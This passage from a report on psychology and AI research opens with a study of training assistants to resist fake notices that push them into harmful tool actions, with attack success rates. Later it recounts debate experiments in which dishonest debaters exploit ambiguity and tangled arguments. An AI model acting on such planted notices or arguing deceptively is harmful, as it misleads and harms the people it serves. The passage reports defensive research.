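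| Model and test | Harmful: untrained | Harmful: trained on genuine notices | Harmful: trained on both | Genuine requests completed: trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.0% |

With the rating question, training on both genuine and fake notices reduced harmful actions far more than the warnings did. After this training, Llama still completed nearly all genuine requests, but Gemma completed noticeably fewer than the 97.5 percent it had completed before. Training on genuine notices alone made both models act on almost every attack. Developers who use only harmless examples to teach an assistant to use tools may therefore weaken its resistance to scams.

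Much of the protection disappeared without the rating question. Llama acted on 70.9 percent of the attacks, and its three training runs differed so much that the true effect relative to the control models could be anything from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase. The training examples contained no rating question, so the models had not simply learned to refuse after seeing one. Writing down a low rating may make a trained model more likely to refuse afterward. Asking an unrelated question first would show whether the subject of the question matters.

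A developer could make the rating a permanent step before every action. In the untrained models, the rating reduced harmful actions without reducing the share of genuine requests completed. Adding a prebunk to the trained models lowered harmful actions further, to 12.9 percent in Llama and 7.4 percent in Gemma, but the models then completed only about three-quarters of genuine requests. The researchers advise against this combination.

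Every refusal in the training data used the same sentence, and the test used the same four tools as the training. The results therefore don't show how the models would behave with unfamiliar tools, or whether the training damaged other abilities.

### What carries over from people

People also show this gap between judgement and action. In laboratory experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues, a video about false choices improved people's recognition of the technique by 0.68 standard deviations, but the quality of their stated sharing decisions by only 0.22. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed the emotional manipulation video from the same series to people scrolling through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of invented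 posts designed to test that technique. The effect disappeared with real posts, and with invented posts that also used other techniques.

Other evidence on human behaviour is mixed. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) found that inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation in a simulation with 2,430 people. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) found no meaningful change in what Twitter users posted or shared, but perhaps only about 7.5 percent of the targeted users saw the video.

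The gap probably has different causes in people and in models. A person scrolling through a feed may forget the lesson or not think to apply it. The models in Kanaan and colleagues' test had the warning and their own rating in the same conversation, and still took harmful actions. Reminding them of the rating just before they acted reduced harmful actions by 16 points on average, about as much as the forewarning did.

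Forewarnings may work for different reasons in models than in people. In people, a forewarning is thought to create a desire to resist manipulation. A model may just be following the instruction to verify before acting, without anything that corresponds to feeling threatened. Researchers could test this by comparing a warning that only describes the danger with an instruction to verify that doesn't mention the danger.

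Inoculation also wears off differently in people and AI models. In people, the effect fades as they forget, and van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a single, simple lesson lasts longer because it is easier to remember. A developer can insert a warning into the prompt of every conversation, so it does not fade between conversations, but it may have less effect as a conversation gets longer. Kanaan and colleagues tested only the immediate effect of such a warning. A model inoculated through training needs no reminder in its prompt, though Raza and colleagues expect models to need "booster" training as new false claims appear.

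Measurement seems to affect models more than people. Roozenbeek and colleagues varied whether 1,068 people judged a post's manipulativeness and trustworthiness before or after saying whether they would share it. The order made no meaningful difference to the effect of inoculation. Everyone answered all the questions, and no one shared anything, so this is only a rough parallel to removing the rating question. But a rating question that does little harm to a human experiment can hide most of a model's weakness, as it did with the trained Llama model. Tests of assistants therefore need a condition in which the request directly follows the notice, with no rating question in between. They should also include genuine requests to measure how much the protection worsens the model's responses to them.

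## How psychologists and AI developers work together

A psychologist can design a sound test of an AI assistant, but the company that makes the assistant decides how long the model stays available and whether to change anything after a bad result. Researchers and companies have tried several ways of sharing that control, but the evidence on which ones work is limited to case histories and documents. Nobody has assigned research teams to different arrangements and compared the results, so a partnership may have gone well more because of the people or the topic than because of its rules.

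Here, a collaboration counts as productive only if other researchers can replicate its findings, its own researchers are free to publish them even if the company dislikes them, and the findings change a product. Few collaborations meet all three conditions.

### What each side needs

Psychologists need developers to keep a model version unchanged during a study and for long enough afterwards that others can check the result. They also need enough queries to test many wordings. Researchers need the model's weights (its parameters) if they want to set an agent's bias by changing its activations, as CoBRA does. Choi and colleagues could search OLMo's training text for the source of a distortion only because OLMo's developers had published it. Usage records would show whether biases found in test problems also occur in real conversations, but companies keep those records private, partly to protect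 users.

Developers need tests that a program can run and score on every candidate version of a model, and they need the results before release, while they can still change it. Academic publishing is slower than that. The models in Cheung and colleagues' comparison of moral advice had been on the market for about a year when the journal article appeared.

### A finding that outlived its model

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the first test of the illusory truth effect on a language model. They gave the same task to 1,000 people and to 1,000 participants simulated by text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Each participant rated statements such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, then rated a second set that included some of the same statements.

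Earlier exposure raised ratings of truth, but not of the other qualities, in both the people and the model. Neither showed the effect when the first rating had also been about truth.

Few studies compare a model's biases with people's this closely, but nobody can now rerun the model's half of this study. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that text-davinci-003 would stop working on 4 January 2024, ten months after the paper came out. OpenAI recommended a replacement with similar training, but a similar model can't show whether the original result was sound.

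The model used in the original study no longer runs, so Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák used four newer models in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026). Griffin let them use the original 100 statements, which are not available online, and answered questions while they designed the study. The newer models gave different results, but the researchers had also changed the task, replacing the first round of ratings with simulated news feeds and the six-point scale with a seven-point one. If the old model still ran, they could have given it the new task and learned whether the task or the model made the difference. Their own study will soon have the same problem, because OpenAI will shut down GPT-5-nano, one of the four models, on 11 December 2026, about three months after the paper appeared.

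Psychologists can't retest the students who answered the disease problem in 1981, but they can recruit other students. Once a developer retires a model, researchers have no population from which to draw another sample.

### How often models disappear

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, checked 74,029 papers on language technology. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model (one whose weights are kept private) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6 percent of those 20,575 papers relied on at least one model that its developer had marked for retirement, and 34.3 percent relied on at least one that no longer ran. In 1,348 papers, none of the closed models they used from these companies still ran. Only 14 percent of the mentions of these models gave an exact version, so the researchers often had to work from a family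 name such as "GPT-4".

Model retirement is only one obstacle to repeating a study. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), researchers started with 69 articles that had used OpenAI's services and could partially reproduce only two. Most of the obstacles they met also affect studies that don't use language models, and only retirement was specific to commercial models. Models can also disappear quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in one study became unavailable from their provider between early June and mid-August 2026.

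OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get only two weeks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which appear in many bias studies, will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced this only three months ahead, despite its six-month rule. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but a psychology department probably couldn't afford it. From 6 January, customers will also be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs themselves, which rules out most outside experiments on how training changes these models. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but that doesn't by itself let outsiders run them.

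Dong and colleagues propose that every paper record the exact model version, the service used to access it, its retirement date if known, and the cost. Researchers should also plan for the model's retirement by publishing its raw answers, running the same test on a named open model for comparison, or stating that exact repetition will be impossible. Other researchers can use saved answers to check the scoring and statistics, but not to test a new wording.

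### Who controls the research

Access to a fixed version of the model depends on who runs the project, as do several other matters. The table shows what usually happens in seven arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Who pays | Who holds the data | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through a public interface | Researchers | Their funders | Researchers hold the answers, the company the model | Nobody, but the company can close an account |
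| Open models and pooled human data | Researchers | Mostly public funders and foundations | Anyone who downloads them | Nobody |
| Social scientists employed by a laboratory | Company and its staff | Company | Company | Company |
| Joint company-university study | Both, within what the company allows | Often the company, for data collection | Mostly the company | Depends on the contract |
| Government institute | Institute | Taxpayers | Institute holds its results, the company the model | Institute, within its agreements with companies |
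| Company access programme | Researchers, on topics the company accepts | Company pays for queries | Researchers hold the answers | Usually nobody, but the company chooses whom to support |
| Data access under EU law | Researchers, on risks named in the law | Researchers' funders | Platform, then approved researchers | Nobody, but the platform can contest the request |

### Testing from outside

Most bias studies of commercial models use the public interface, where customers pay for each query. Cost is seldom a serious obstacle for short text problems. Even the large test battery by Malberg and colleagues cost less than $1,000 in model fees.

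The company has no say over the questions or the paper, but it controls the conditions of the experiment. It may update a model without notice, or its safety filter may block the materials, as happened when Xiao and Yu tried to give Fable 5 a record of failed searches. Dong and colleagues point out that the same model can have different default settings when a researcher uses it through another company's service, and that some services may supply a different model. No major conference in their field asks researchers to report which service they used.

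Access programmes give some researchers free queries. OpenAI's has offered credits of up to $1,000, and Anthropic's has supported work on safety and alignment. Credits of that size would pay for a large battery of text problems, but they do not give researchers access to model weights or usage records, or keep a model available for longer. Researchers who hope for another grant may also hesitate to embarrass the company that awards it.

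Testers who look for failures risk breaking a company's terms of service. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for AI testing, in which companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly, or suspend their accounts. The promise would not oblige a company to share anything beyond what its public interface offers.

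### Centaur and Psych-101

Open models avoid many of these problems, because researchers who have downloaded the weights can keep them. Marcel Binz and colleagues at Helmholtz Munich, a public research centre, used one to build Centaur, a model that predicts what people will do in psychological experiments. They assembled Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the collection to predict each person's choices.

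Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than the specialised psychological models the team compared it with. Public bodies and foundations paid for the work, and anyone can download the model and the training data. Meta could not block the results, because it had already released Llama's weights. In Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the team says its public setting gives it the freedom to pursue basic questions that industry often skips.

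Other researchers question how much Centaur explains. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour rather than cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. On this view, a program could predict the reversal in the disease problem perfectly without helping psychologists understand its cause.

Binz and colleagues once used Centaur to help find an explanation for people's choices in an earlier experiment. Participants had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The team then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, and found that people had always picked the product with fewer favourable ratings that a more reliable expert favoured. A rule that blended the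 two strategies fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did, and a person can read and criticise that rule. This answers part of the objection, though the explanation came from the researchers' rule and not from Centaur.

### What a larger collection revealed

Psych-101's successor depended on many laboratories sharing their data. The organisers asked contributors to the project's online repository, *Psych-201*, for every individual response, a text version of the experiment, and the code that produced it. In return, contributors could become co-authors. The organisers hoped for data from nearly a million participants and reached 208,021, about three and a half times as many as in Psych-101.

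Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used it to compare pretrained models with versions that had received further training. For each model they calculated

score = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(the person's actual response)

where N is the number of responses and p is the probability the model gave to what the person did. Lower is better. A model that always gives the actual response a probability of 80 percent scores 0.22, and one that gives it 50 percent scores 0.69. Predicting people includes predicting their mistakes. In one transcript, a participant who had to separate real words from invented ones rejected "seaplane".

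Instruction tuning and reasoning training made the models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison, by an average of 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations respectively. These effects are small, but the decline grew across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. In contrast, Centaur, which was trained on human choices, predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its starting model did on tasks outside its training data.

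AI companies tune models to be useful assistants, but psychologists who use them to simulate people would often do better with the untuned versions, which companies have less reason to provide. Even Alibaba, which releases open models, has not released the larger untuned versions of its latest Qwen generations.

Binz and colleagues also gave the models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers, but this hardly changed how well the models predicted that person's behaviour, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) recruited people to complete several decision tasks each, then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. The model predicted new participants' choices better than Centaur did, and the gain depended on using that same person's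 earlier behaviour.

Asano and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, could build on Centaur without asking a company for access. They also let participants withhold their data from public release, and ten of 601 did. The experiments in these projects are easy to repeat and the researchers are free to publish, but none of the papers reports a change to a commercial assistant.

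### Social scientists inside laboratories

Psychologists employed by an AI developer are better placed to change its products than those outside the company. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued for hiring social scientists. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of their answers, so the judges' biases can cause faults in the model. Irving and Askell were interested in debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. Models of the time could not argue well enough to test it, so Irving and Askell suggested experiments in which people played the debaters as well as the judge.

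OpenAI ran such experiments on debate, a safety method it was developing. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguous language, and they changed the rules to make this harder. They later described a problem they had not solved, in which a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater knew it was wrong but could not find the faulty step. The researchers published this result even though it was unwelcome for the company.

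Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Askell went on to lead work on the character of Anthropic's Claude. Work like Askell's shapes a product directly, which outside researchers can seldom do. But the employer decides which internal results to publish. Readers therefore can't tell from the published debate experiments how often companies leave unfavourable findings unpublished, and outsiders usually lack the model versions and records they would need to repeat the published work.

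### Independence by permission

The best-documented partnership between a technology company and universities concerned social media feeds rather than language models. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook, now Meta, agreed to study the effects of Facebook and Instagram with outside academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker. With users' consent, the researchers changed some feeds for about three months. In one experiment, they showed posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. People spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

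The contract protected the academics in several ways. They took no payment from Meta, although the company paid to collect the data. The teams registered their plans before the analysis, and the lead academics made the final decisions about the papers' content. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. After publication, other researchers could apply to an archive for data with identifying details removed.

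Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew what data existed and how the platform worked. The academics could refuse to change a conclusion, but they relied on the company to learn which questions they could ask.

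In a 2024 dispute over the experiment, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking system around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in ordinary feeds. The experiment therefore compared the new feeds with an unusual version of the old one. Researchers studying a company's AI assistant could face the same problem if the company updates it during the study, so their contract should require the company to log every change.

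The project did well on freedom to publish, but its experiment is only partly repeatable because outsiders cannot run it again without Meta. The project also did not require Meta to act on the findings.

### Government institutes and rights of access

A government institute can get terms from companies that a university could not. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests some models before release. Taxpayers fund it and its staff choose the tests, but the companies give it early access voluntarily.

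The institute also works with academic social scientists. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study was published in *Science*, though few companies would welcome that finding about their products. The institute has its own weakness, because a government can change its priorities or cut its budget.

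EU law goes further for data held by large online platforms and search engines. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply through national regulators for data that the public can't see. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish the results free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. A platform can't veto the findings, but it can ask the regulator to amend a request if it does not have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

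This right could help researchers who simulate how rumours spread, since their forecasts depend heavily on how often people share a story. Platform records contain what people did, which is a more direct measure than asking them in a survey what they think they would do. The article is less useful for studying assistants, because it covers a chatbot only if regulators class the service as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, researchers gain a right to data but not to the model's weights.

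The same article also covers public data, where enforcement has begun. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

### Agreeing on the test in advance

Preregistration is a useful protection however psychologists and developers arrange their work. Researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they collect the data, so they can't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. Acerbi and Stubbersfield did this for their transmission chains. Preregistration is easier to evade with models than with people, because a researcher can run an entire experiment in an afternoon, look at the answers and then register the "prediction". Registering a test before the model's release would prevent this, and would also let developers run the finished test on release day.

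In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design an experiment together, often with a neutral arbiter, and agree beforehand on what each theory predicts. Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig did this with Barbara Mellers in 2001. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about why people sometimes rate two events together as more likely than one of them, and whether the error disappears when the question asks about numbers of people instead of probabilities. They still interpreted the results differently afterward, but they had agreed on the experiments and published them in one paper.

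Some disputes in research on models would suit this method. For example, Malberg and colleagues found framing effects in the opposite direction from Kraishan, though both used problems from the same battery. Together they could agree on the controls for a sound test, run one set of problems on the same models and score the results with both formulas.

In the first Many Labs project (2014), 36 groups of participants took part in 13 psychological experiments, and ten of the effects clearly replicated, including anchoring and the framing effect in the disease problem. This showed that these effects did not depend on one laboratory or one group of students. But if 36 laboratories query the same model, they are all testing the same participant, so their agreement would mainly rule out a mistake in one team's code or prompt.

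Psychologists and computer scientists also need to mean the same thing by "bias". Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026) taught a half-day tutorial on this at a language-technology conference in Rabat in March. Their description of it, *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, argues that many studies of models treat every psychological effect as a bias and overlook that it might be useful. At the tutorial, participants tried to detect a single bias, such as a preference for options in a certain position, in multilingual models. Hertwig also took part in the earlier collaboration with Kahneman, so he gives computer scientists a direct link to the old dispute over what counts as an error.

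### Tests that both sides can reuse

Reusable test collections come closest to meeting the needs of both psychologists and AI developers. Wu and colleagues worked with more than 30 laboratories to put 258 experiments from 100 papers into CogGym, with support from the MIT Quest for Intelligence. Each experiment is a file that contains the instructions, materials, questions and human answers, which a program can turn into a web page for people or a prompt for a model. An AI agent drafts the file and a researcher corrects it against the original, which takes about an hour per experiment.

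The main measure, R², is the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's average answers account for. The best of 50 models reached 0.59 on text experiments. Comparing two halves of the original human sample with each other would give about 0.93, after correcting for their smaller size, so noise in the human data doesn't fully explain the gap.

To check whether the conversion had changed the experiments, the researchers reran 15 of them with 521 new people. The new answers matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers could learn nothing about their models from a test collection that can't reproduce its own human results, yet few of the bias batteries include such a check.

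CogGym does not yet handle experiments in which one answer determines the next question. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that can, described in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*. It uses a language model to turn a published paper into a program with two basic commands, one that shows participants something and one that asks them a question. Ordinary code decides what happens in between, so the program can run several rounds or let participants respond to each other.

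Papers often leave out details that such a program needs, such as the exact order of the tasks. The tool marks these gaps for a researcher to fill. Twelve social scientists tried it on studies they knew and together reviewed 98 marked problems. All of them completed the process. They saw uses for it in planning studies and testing AI, but stressed that simulated answers can't replace human ones. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the rebuilt studies gave the original results with new participants.

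A developer can run files like these on every new version, as the insurer's developer would run the repair-cost test after each update. An outside body could hold some experiments privately and run them itself to keep them out of training data, though developers would then have to trust a test they can't inspect.

### Weighing close access against independence

Researchers benefit most from close access to a developer when they study how a model is trained or used. Queries through a public interface cannot show which stage of training produced a bias, or how often an assistant's anchoring affects a customer's decision. Independence matters most when the findings could hurt the company's sales, but relying on the company for access can weaken it because the company can withdraw that access. Even researchers with a contractual right to publish anything may soften a paper because they want to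 work with the next model.

The cases suggest dividing the work among several groups rather than relying on one partnership. University researchers can develop a test on open models, where others can repeat it, and register it before a commercial model is released. The company can run the test on versions that outsiders never see and use the results to change the model. An outside group, such as a public institute, can then run the same test on the released version and publish the result whatever it is. The company might still tune its model to the test, so the outside group should add new problems each time.

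The contract matters more when a study needs usage records or model weights that only the company holds. Wagner's criticism suggests that researchers should receive a full description of the available data before they choose their questions. Meta's emergency changes are a reason to require a log of updates. The company should be able to delay a paper only for a short, fixed period, to protect privacy or security. It should also keep the tested version of the model available to other researchers for several years, or at least deposit the raw answers, so that others can check the findings.

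Developers have little reason to accept such terms unless customers or regulators ask for them. An insurer or hospital choosing an assistant could require independent test results on problems from its own field. That would give developers a commercial reason to admit outside testers and fix what they find.
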